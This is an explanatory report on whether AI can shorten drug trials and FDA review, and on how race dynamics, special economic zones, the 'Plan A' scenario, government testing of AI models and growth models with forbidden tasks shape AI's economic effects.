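As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In two Phase 3 trials, 61% and 52% of patients had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 4 to 5% on a placebo and about 16% on an older pill (Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). It completely cleared the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients as the rival drug Sotyktu did (BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). Takeda, its owner, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

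The label "AI-designed" is disputable here, because the chemists also relied on physics-based simulations. Sotyktu acts on the same protein, so AI helped find a better molecule for a target scientists already understood.

Insilico's rentosertib is a harder test of AI, because the company credits AI with choosing both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and 71 people are too few to show whether the drug works. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026.

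### Finding patients

Rentosertib's new trial also shows how long recruitment can take. Each of its 320 patients receives treatment for 52 weeks. The trial started recruiting in September 2026, and its last main measurement is due in October 2029, so the last patient will probably join around October 2028. Recruitment will therefore take about twice as long as each patient's treatment, even though each of the 47 hospitals needs to find only one patient every three or four months.

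AI could search medical records for people who qualify for a trial. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials cheaper and faster, lists this among the ways AI can help "at the margins". The gain could be larger for this trial, since halving the recruitment time would save a year. But eligible patients would still have to live near enough to a hospital and agree to take part.

American companies also need permission to start a Phase 1 trial, which both an ethics board and the FDA review. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval, and the company then notifies the regulator, which can stop a trial that looks unsafe. Teslo reports that Australian hospitals start giving people the drug about twice as fast as American ones, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

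Ethics boards also cause delays. Roots of Progress describes one that wanted people having a heart attack to read and sign a four-page form listing every possible risk. In 2026 the American health department announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up trials as the country loses ground to China. The main doubt about the plan is in the title of Bilodeau's *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026).

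### Stronger drugs and smaller trials

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge numbers of people to tell a small benefit from chance. The standard calculation supports him. Suppose a share p₁ of untreated people have a bad outcome during the trial, and a drug reduces the share to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly this many people:

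n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

In a hypothetical trial of a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, 4% of untreated patients would break a bone.

| Patients who break a bone on the drug | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,300 | 10,600 |
| 2% | 1,140 | 2,280 |
| 1% | 420 | 840 |

A drug that prevented three quarters of fractures would need a trial less than a tenth the size of the trial for a drug that prevented a quarter. The trial would not necessarily be shorter, though, because researchers would still have to wait for fractures to occur.

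Safety also limits how small a trial can be. A side effect that appears in none of 300 people could still affect about one person in 100, and ruling out side effects more common than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people. By the formula above, a dozen patients in each group would probably have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo, but Takeda's application rests on results from nearly 3,000. AI could reduce that number only if it could also predict rare harms well enough for a regulator to rely on its predictions.

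Companies can also drop or shorten studies. Many trials let researchers check the results partway through and stop if the benefit is already overwhelming. Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, lunsekimig. It says this saved at least a year, which is more time than a faster review could save.

### Early markers and later checks

A trial ends sooner if researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes early and predicts the final result. In osteoporosis, for example, they might measure bone density instead of fractures. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a drug for a rare bile duct cancer, because 46% of patients responded to it in a 116-person trial with no comparison group. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug using a platform that combines machine learning with laboratory work, so some people might count it as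 the first approved AI drug.

Markers also influence which diseases companies work on. According to a 2015 study that Teslo cites, the FDA relied on early markers in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours.

AI can search old trial data for new markers, but a regulator still has to accept them. Researchers took 12 years to get the FDA to accept bone density as a marker. According to Teslo, the science was ready, but companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for something every competitor could use, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque.

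The FDA has reason to be cautious about accepting a change in a blood level as proof that a drug works. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, and people had hoped this would protect the heart. In September 2026 the company reported that the drug had not reduced the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. If the FDA had approved it based on blood levels alone, patients might have taken an ineffective drug for years.

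The FDA can also approve a drug based on an early marker and require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. This gets medicines to patients sooner, but it weakens the incentive Carpenter sees in approval regulation, because a company that is already selling a drug gains little from a trial that might end its sales. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, dropped it in 2024 without finishing the trial that would have shown whether it slowed the disease.

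### Simulated patients

Several companies now run trials on virtual patients. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates people who meet a trial's entry criteria and models how the drug would affect them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results came out, and by October it had been right in five of six. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would fail, although Novartis's chief executive had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year.

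The simulation got five of six outcomes right, which is promising, but tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine. It was wrong about pelacarsen, which it predicted would succeed. Regulators most need simulations to catch drugs like this, which change the intended blood measurement without helping the patient.

Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemical systems, said in 2026 that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. For now, simulations look more useful for deciding which trials to run than for replacing them. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so cancelling even a few that would fail would free money and patients for testing better drugs.

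### The FDA's own AI

The FDA launched Elsa, an internal chatbot that drafts and summarises documents, in June 2025. At a conference in May 2026, officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). If AI did all of this gathering, reviewers could review about twice as many files. The agency has also combined more than 40 data systems into one, which Elsa is beginning to search directly.

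In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies. The FDA (2026) says its experts verify all of the current version's inputs and outputs, but the announcement gives no error rate for scientific work.

The FDA is also short of staff. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, left in May 2026, as did the agency's head of AI. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority, but Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) quotes an outside specialist who says it is unclear who now leads the work.

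### What fast reviews looked like

Giving selected drugs priority has cut FDA review times much more than using AI has been shown to. In June 2025 Makary announced a voucher that promised a decision in one or two months for drugs that served national priorities. The first four approvals all met the deadline, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). At least two of these were easier to review than a new medicine, since one was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and another was a form of an antibiotic that the agency first approved in 2002.

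By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. But Reuters reported that month that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026), though the agency says work on it continues. Companies had complained that they could not tell how the FDA chose the drugs, and an internal memo confirmed that a senior official had interfered in the review of a diabetes drug (BioSpace, *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*, 2026). Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's office for new drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

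Shortening the review by ten months would take only 6 to 8% off a 10-to-15-year path. Ten months can matter enormously to a patient with a fatal disease, but it is a small part of the time saving that Amodei's forecast requires.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the best evidence that drug approval can be much faster. Moderna gave its mRNA vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, nine months later.

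Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps. Moderna started Phase 2 in May and Phase 3 in July while it was still following volunteers from Phase 1. Operation Warp Speed paid factories to make doses while the trials were still running. The FDA took 18 days to decide once it had the full application.

The final trial was not shortened much. It enrolled 30,000 people, who received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. The FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to be followed for two months after that dose. Because the virus was so widespread, 95 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19 by mid-November, 90 of them in the placebo group. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease could have taken years to record as many cases.

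Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". Giving the doses and waiting for them to take effect took six weeks, so a two-month approval would have had to rely on antibody levels or on something like Shulman's challenge trials. Doctors would also have known less about safety. Even the real trial was too small to reveal that the vaccine could occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which doctors noticed only after millions of people had received it. Even so, critics quoted by Roots of Progress think the FDA was too slow, because it took weeks to arrange meetings while thousands of people were dying every day.

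The speed of pandemic approvals did not carry over to ordinary medicines. Standard reviews still take 10 to 12 months. In early 2026 the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, and reversed that decision only after President Trump reportedly spoke to the commissioner. The pandemic was unusual in that people blamed regulators for delay.

### Whether trials remain the bottleneck

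Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better molecule makes success more likely but does little to shorten the trial, because recruiting patients and watching a slow disease take as long for a good drug as for a bad one. Her main example is osteoporosis, which has an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of its Phase 3 trials succeed. If failure were the main obstacle, many companies should be developing osteoporosis drugs, but only two drugs remain in late trials. These trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion each.

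She adds that AI needs data from people before it can reliably predict what will happen in people. Most current systems learn mainly from cells and animals. Human data come from early trials, so slow trials also delay the development of AI that is supposed to make those trials unnecessary.

Amodei would reply that companies can test many drugs at once. If each drug needed about a year and only a few attempts, a decade would leave plenty of time, even if no single trial became much faster. A reader's comment on Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, argues that today's slow trials matter little because AI capable of compressing a century of science into 5 to 10 years would change the methods too. The osteoporosis case is also weaker than it looks. Current drugs need enormous trials partly because their effect is modest, and the table above shows how quickly the required trial size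 falls as a drug gets better.

The supply of patients limits how many trials can run in parallel. Testing ten times as many drugs in trials of today's size would cost about $1.4 trillion a year and require ten times as many volunteers, but a hospital testing rentosertib may find only one every few months. Trials would therefore also have to be much smaller, which would make rare side effects harder to detect.

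How quickly a drug can be approved depends on the disease. For conditions such as infections and psoriasis, where the outcome shows within weeks, a drug that works very well could plausibly go from first volunteer to approval in a year. Effects on ageing take much longer to show, and Amodei says that researchers need reliable markers of ageing to learn faster. Without a marker that regulators accept, a trial that began in 2030 might not show that a drug lengthens life until the 2050s, however quickly AI had designed it.

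## Special economic zones, rivalry between states and new permits for AI

A country that approves a medicine years after its neighbours mostly harms its own patients, but one that is slow to approve factories can lose them, along with the tax revenue and weapons they would have provided. Many forecasts of rapid institutional change depend on this difference. They assume that the gains from waiving rules, and the danger of rivals waiving theirs first, will outweigh governments' reasons for caution.

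### The competition argument

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One lets AI design factories and robots build them, and its economy grows by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth used in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The other keeps requiring permits and hearings, and its economy grows by 3% a year. After ten years the first economy is about ten times the size of the second, and the first country can outspend the second on everything, including its army. Officials in the second country would notice the gap within a year or two, so they would have a reason to loosen these requirements long before it grew that large.

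*AI 2027* builds its plot around this pressure. In the story, China creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026 and directs more than 80% of its new AI chips there. In 2028 the United States and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual red tape.

Governments have long used special economic zones to try policies they were not ready to adopt everywhere. China opened Shenzhen to foreign companies in 1980 under looser rules than the rest of the country. An American president would find this harder, because statutes such as the Clean Air Act apply everywhere unless Congress makes an exception. But a president could put a zone on federal land, where local planning rules have much less force.

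The zones that people have proposed are meant to secure land and power for data centres, a much more modest aim than an economy planned by AI. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* argues that building data centres in a few chosen areas would reduce the number of parties who have to agree and allow the cost of new electricity supply to be shared. OpenAI has called for "AI Economic Zones", which SiliconANGLE (2025) compared to the AI growth zones that Britain was planning.

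OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) supports its case with the history of the car, arguing that regulation stunted the industry in Britain, where some of the earliest cars appeared. From 1865 British law did require someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament did not lift the worst restrictions until 1896. Yet by the 1930s Britain was Europe's largest car maker, so the rules may have deprived it of a head start but did not prevent it from building a major industry.

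### Export bans and nuclear weapons

Erdil and Besiroglu looked for earlier technologies that increased output as much as AI might, and the machines of the Industrial Revolution were among the closest they found. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to stop other countries from catching up. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people frequently smuggled machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left despite the ban. By the 1840s officials saw the bans as futile and Parliament repealed them.

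This example, which rests on one historian's account, is only a partial guide to AI. Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that its own factories used freely, so foreign governments had no reason to help enforce the bans and good reason to welcome smugglers. The closest modern equivalent is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. By contrast, a government that limits a technology at home can use its own police and courts, and mainly needs the support of its own voters. The British bans also lasted for decades. If they delayed the spread of machines by even five years, a similar delay to AI would matter a great deal if AI were otherwise expected to transform the economy within ten years.

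Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's effects but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because they expect it to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. A country can replace nuclear power with gas, but it is in danger if it gives up the bomb while its enemy builds one. Governments did agree on arms control, but it was imperfect and did not stop more countries from getting the bomb. AI offers military power and also far more money than nuclear energy did.

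The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to people who hope to control AI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, more than 80 years after the first test, nine do. Treaties and pressure from allies evidently can slow the spread of something that governments badly want. But a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can track, and that need does not shrink over time.

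Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a developer could reach the same performance after five years with between 1/13 and 1/100 of the computing power. A government that begins by monitoring a few enormous data centres might end up having to monitor thousands of ordinary computer rooms.

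Competition also puts much less pressure on some rules than on others. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from hospitals and courtrooms unless a person supervised it. A country with such laws might have worse hospitals, but it would not lose them to a rival, and no foreign court could take over its cases. Rivalry could therefore lead states to loosen rules on robot factories while clinics, courts and benefit offices stayed as slow as before.

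### The case against racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safety rules to win an AI race defeats its own purpose. Abiri says the case for doing so depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that a country that wins the race without them ends up safer.

Part of Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead in AI is a ranking in which users vote for the better of two chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly 12 times the private investment. Methods spread through published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, a country that drops its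 safety rules accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models would help propagandists and people trying to make biological weapons. Each country that drops its rules gives the others a reason to do the same, so they all become less safe.

His figures probably exaggerate how quickly rivals catch up. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that American companies still had a clear lead in August 2026. Users' votes are a poor measure of a model's ability to do difficult work, because most models now answer everyday questions well. A lead of a few months could also become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* reports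 early signs of this speed-up and predicts that it will increase competition between nations.

Abiri's argument about rules for AI models applies less well to rules for industry. Rivals can copy software within months, but they could not build a thousand factories that quickly. A country that built its robot industry first would still have it after other countries had equally good AI. So a government might gain from deregulating its factories even if it gained nothing from deregulating its AI companies.

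Governments can also use strict rules to compete. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments choose whether to regulate and companies choose whether to comply, or leave if the rules are too costly, as Google left China. Countries might tolerate their differences or agree on common rules, or one large market might set the standard for the others, as the European Union did when its charger rule led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. The world might also split into separate markets, each with its own AI products.

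Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like training data and computing infrastructure but to cooperate where it benefits them. China's strict controls on foreign AI systems already fit this pattern. The researchers worry most that rules will converge because companies persuade governments everywhere not to regulate them. In September 2026 all the G20 members endorsed principles that favour rules for individual sectors over new AI regulators, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles are not binding, but they lean towards the outcome that worries Lancieri and colleagues.

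### Voters and data centres

Voters may not agree to rapid construction even when their government wants it. On 3 November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Capital B, a news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

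Opponents had already organised in many of these places, so the results may overstate opposition in the rest of the country. A company that loses in one county can try the next, and counties compete for tax revenue much as countries do. But years of politicians telling Americans that they were in an AI race with China did not persuade these voters. The whole country would share the harm of losing the race, but people who live near the data centres needed to win it bear most of the local burden.

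A government could try to avoid such votes by putting zones on remote land or by paying the neighbours. Hiding an entire robot economy would be harder, because it would need much more land and power than today's data centres. Better rules for AI models alone would not calm people. The Center for American Progress sees the anger at data centres as part of a wider distrust of AI and wants Congress to address the fear of losing jobs as well.

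### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which AI brings many more permits. The group calls this scenario, "Plan A", "a recommendation, not a prediction". As in *AI 2027*, the United States and China confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, but in Plan A the zones are meant to let inspectors watch it.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains the agreement behind the zones. Alexander contributed to the scenario. In it, the two countries tell chip makers to sell AI chips only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other. Both countries raise the limit on what AI may do at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. The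 pause gives researchers time to learn how to make more powerful systems safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

Growth could upset the agreement. If the two economies started equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. New technology could also help someone make biological weapons. The two countries therefore monitor all AI-assisted industry and limit growth in robot and chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for each robot's permit.

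The limit is loose by today's standards. If it rose fourfold each year, it would reach 1.28 billion robots in 2034, nearly four for every American. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a tighter cap of one doubling a year but still report economic growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33. Few people would have jobs by the late 2030s, and the proceeds of growth would fund a dividend to every citizen.

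The price of a permit also shows how strong the incentive to cheat would be. A company would pay $200,000 only if it expected the robot to earn at least that much after the costs of building and running it. A company that hid 10,000 robots from inspectors would save $2 billion. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot and how to divide the permits. China would object to a formula that reduced its lead in factory robots, and the United States to one that preserved it.

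### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections can detect cheating but cannot make the United States or China want the deal. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also argues that the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. The United States cannot reorganise an industry overnight, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve treaties. China can mobilise industry quickly but is badly suited to letting outsiders inspect its military-linked projects.

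The inspection technology is not ready either. Friedman notes that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, but the project's own assessment says important work on physical inspection has not started or is behind schedule.

*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, by Zvi, a blogger who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, collects other objections. Several reviewers think China would never sign a deal that left it in second place. Zvi agrees that this would be difficult, but replies that peace agreements often look impossible until somebody signs them, and that hardly anyone in January 2020 would have predicted months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in cash payments. Other critics think AI will spread through the economy far more slowly than the scenario suggests. That would make the growth figures wrong but would affect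 the recommendations less.

Some critics would prefer to shut down advanced AI research. The planners think an agreement to do so would be unstable, partly because it would not give countries a growing income. One reader of the announcement suggested that an American government frightened enough to sign Plan A would simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario does not cover.

The planners share many of these doubts. Friedman reports that they see a 3 to 15% chance of something like Plan A happening, and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years. They are more optimistic about catching cheats. In a discussion below Zvi's review, one of them estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

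Alexander uses the history of arms control to argue for finishing within a decade or two. The main US-Russian nuclear treaties lasted decades before lapsing, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The enforcement problem that Erdil and Besiroglu identified would also grow. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments could leave ordinary computers alone at first, but accepts that they might later have to redesign or limit consumer chips if production roughly doubled from its current level.

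### When drug-style approval would suit AI

Governments are closer to approving AI models than to selling permits for robots. Carpenter defines approval regulation by the experiments a company must run before it may sell a product, and in 2024 he gave several reasons why this kind of regulation would be difficult to apply to advanced AI.

To approve an AI model, a regulator has to know what the product is. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers keep updating their models, and other companies build those models into their own products. It is therefore unclear which company should apply, or when an update becomes a new product. The regulator also has to know which harms to look for. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can estimate the risk of a harm that nobody has thought of. And a drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas a model can harm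 people who have never used it, for example by helping someone attack a hospital's computers. Carpenter thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI rules, could solve some of these problems.

By this reasoning, approval is most promising for specific dangers that researchers can test. Hacking is a good candidate because testers can ask a model to break into a copy of a real system and see whether it succeeds. A general judgement that a model is "safe" would be much harder to support with evidence.

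### What governments required in late 2026

In the United States, AI testing is formally voluntary for companies. By spring 2026, all five leading American developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

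In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June asking companies to show the government powerful models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. The order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and received permission for a broad release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview.

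The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to favour one company or political party. The episode also complicates the competition argument, because a government determined to beat China held back some of the best American models. But the delay to GPT-5.6 was short, and a newer version of Fable was on public sale by November.

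In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published the framework by September. Under Carpenter's definition, this arrangement is closer to a veto than to approval regulation. A drug company runs expensive trials because it knows roughly what evidence the FDA will accept, but an AI company cannot plan its experiments around criteria that the president might change at will. Outsiders also cannot check whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to take such decisions on trust.

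California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on advanced AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat have released a draft bill that would require developers to disclose information about their models and report serious safety incidents. The bill would also create independent organisations to check them, and would block some state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

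Other governments also stop short of drug-style approval. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, but not to wait for permission before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. China proposed a general licence for generative AI services in 2023 and then dropped it, although Abiri notes that it kept security assessments and a requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

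In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should make testing of AI models compulsory, as it does for cars and medicines. He points out that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small to assess models systematically. The FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year, although it has far more products to review. Without more money and a legal power to demand evidence, CAISI can examine the models that companies choose to send it, but it cannot make them run experiments.

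## How economic models represent institutions

Laws and agencies affect how much AI will add to the economy, for example by determining whether companies need a licence to release an AI model. Economists who forecast AI's contribution can leave these institutions out, so that businesses use AI as soon as it is good and cheap enough. They can treat them as fixed, by marking some tasks as ones that AI may never do. Or they can make them responsive, so that governments relax a rule once it becomes expensive enough. Economists who agree about the technology can forecast very different growth rates depending on which approach they use.

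### The arithmetic of forbidden tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much AI could raise output if it could take over most tasks but not all. They picture the economy as a very large number of equally important tasks. If I_i is the amount of work that goes into task i, and A is productivity, output is:

Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is below zero, the tasks complement each other, so doing more of one helps little unless the others also increase. For example, a hospital that did ten times as many scans but had no more doctors to act on them would not cure ten times as many patients.

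Before AI, the best plan is to spread the available work, I, evenly over all the tasks, which gives an output of A × I. AI then takes over every task except a share f, and does its tasks so cheaply that they stop holding anything back. This alone multiplies output by f^(1/ρ). The people who used to do the automated tasks also move to the remaining ones, which then get 1/f times as much work as before. The most that output can rise is the product of the two:

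f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If AI can do all but a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, each effect multiplies output by ten, so output rises 100-fold. The table shows results for stronger complementarity and more forbidden tasks. Its last column gives the longest the full rise could take with growth still averaging 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

| Tasks AI cannot do (f) | ρ | Rise in output | Rise if displaced workers cannot move | Longest period for 30% growth |
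|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 18 years |
| 10% | −2 | 32-fold | 3.2-fold | 13 years |
| 30% | −1 | 11-fold | 3.3-fold | 9 years |
| 30% | −2 | 6.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 7 years |

Output rises sixfold even in the table's worst case, so Erdil and Besiroglu think bottlenecks of this kind are a weak objection to explosive growth. They regard ρ = −2 as pessimistic. Estimates of how easily American firms replace workers with machines imply values between about −1.2 and −0.14. But those estimates describe machines and workers in general, so they provide little evidence about how well an economy could do without a judge's ruling or a drug regulator's approval, for which there may be no substitute.

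### What a required signature does

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every benefit claim. AI can gather the evidence and draft the decision, so those tasks fall outside f, but the approval stays inside f however good the AI becomes. The courtroom and hospital laws that Erdil and Besiroglu mention would have the same effect.

Inside one office, the signature and the rest of the case are perfect complements, because ten drafted decisions with one signature make only one valid decision. In the formula, this is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, where output can rise to at most 1/f times its former level, as in Amdahl's law. The benefits official still needs ten of her former 24 minutes to read each file, so f is 0.42 and the limit is again 2.4 times as many decisions as before.

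If she signs after 14 seconds instead, f falls to about 0.01 and the office can decide about 100 times as many under the same law. The size of f therefore depends on how carefully people do what the statute requires, not just on the statute's wording. Forecasters who assume that human review will permanently slow growth are also assuming that reviewers will keep reading what they sign.

Legal restrictions may also stop people from moving into the remaining tasks. A displaced clerk cannot become a judge or a surgeon without years of training and a licence. If nobody could move, the 100-fold rise in the table would be only tenfold, and the smallest rise would be 1.8-fold, which is less than three years of explosive growth would produce. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the rise is smaller if people don't move, but they assume free movement in their main figures.

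The calculation leaves out waiting periods. The 21 days that an English council must allow for comments and most of the year that a patient spends in a trial take up almost no working time, so they barely add to f. Rules like these can delay the rise in output, but they do not lower the level it can eventually reach.

### What Erdil and Besiroglu concede

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their other arguments for explosive growth. The formula treats AI's work on automated tasks as unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers.

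They also have no good evidence for the value of f. They treat 25% as pessimistic, but accept that the argument itself does not rule it out. They find 25% less implausible if people cannot trust AI to work unsupervised. With ρ = −2, a 25% share limits the rise to eightfold, and they think it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth.

Their most important concession is that the formula gives the size of the rise but not how long it takes. A 100-fold rise over ten years means growth of 58% a year, while the same rise over 40 years means 12%, which would be extraordinary but not explosive by their definition. They say that long delays are possible and that their arguments against expecting them are not decisive. Legal institutions probably matter most through their effect on this timing. A country that takes 40 years to let AI into its courts, clinics and building sites may reach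 the same level of output as one that takes ten, but its people would experience a much slower change.

### Their verdict on regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. They consider a ban on unsupervised AI in some activities, limits on the largest training runs, and copyright rulings that keep developers from using data. They think each could slow AI down, and that a few large and visible failures might frighten governments into trying to do so.

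They doubt that such limits would last. To prevent explosive growth, a restriction would have to hold for several decades across a large part of the world, perhaps all of it. People would have a powerful reason to lift or evade it, because output could otherwise grow tenfold several times over. Enforcement would also get harder as the cost of training a capable model fell. In principle that cost could fall very far, since the human brain reaches human ability with very little energy and data. To enforce a ban on systems that cheap, governments would need surveillance on a scale nobody has attempted. Past attempts to hold back valuable technology, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery, give little reason to expect success.

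This verdict covers only restrictions aimed at AI, the only kind they examine. Requirements for building permits, grid connections and drug trials slow a project whether a person or an AI designed it, and governments can keep them in place without passing new laws or tracking chips. The argument that cheap AI escapes surveillance does not apply to factories, which are easy to find. Only their point about incentives applies to these requirements, because a permit system that blocks enormous gains gives people a strong reason to change it.

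They rate the regulation objection "unlikely" to succeed but several others "very unlikely", so regulation is among the more serious objections. If AI that can do nearly all human work arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, taking all the objections together. They add that the objections are connected. If such AI turned out to be less valuable than their models predict, governments would find it easier to restrict, because they would give up less by doing so.

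### Models that leave rules out

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, links three calculations. The first converts investment into computing power for AI, the second converts computing power into a share of automated tasks, and the third converts automation into output, some of which is reinvested in computing power. Users can change the assumptions on a website. The model includes several factors that slow growth, such as the cost of expanding quickly, the scarcity of things like land, and a fixed parameter, ρ, for how far human and AI tasks complement each other.

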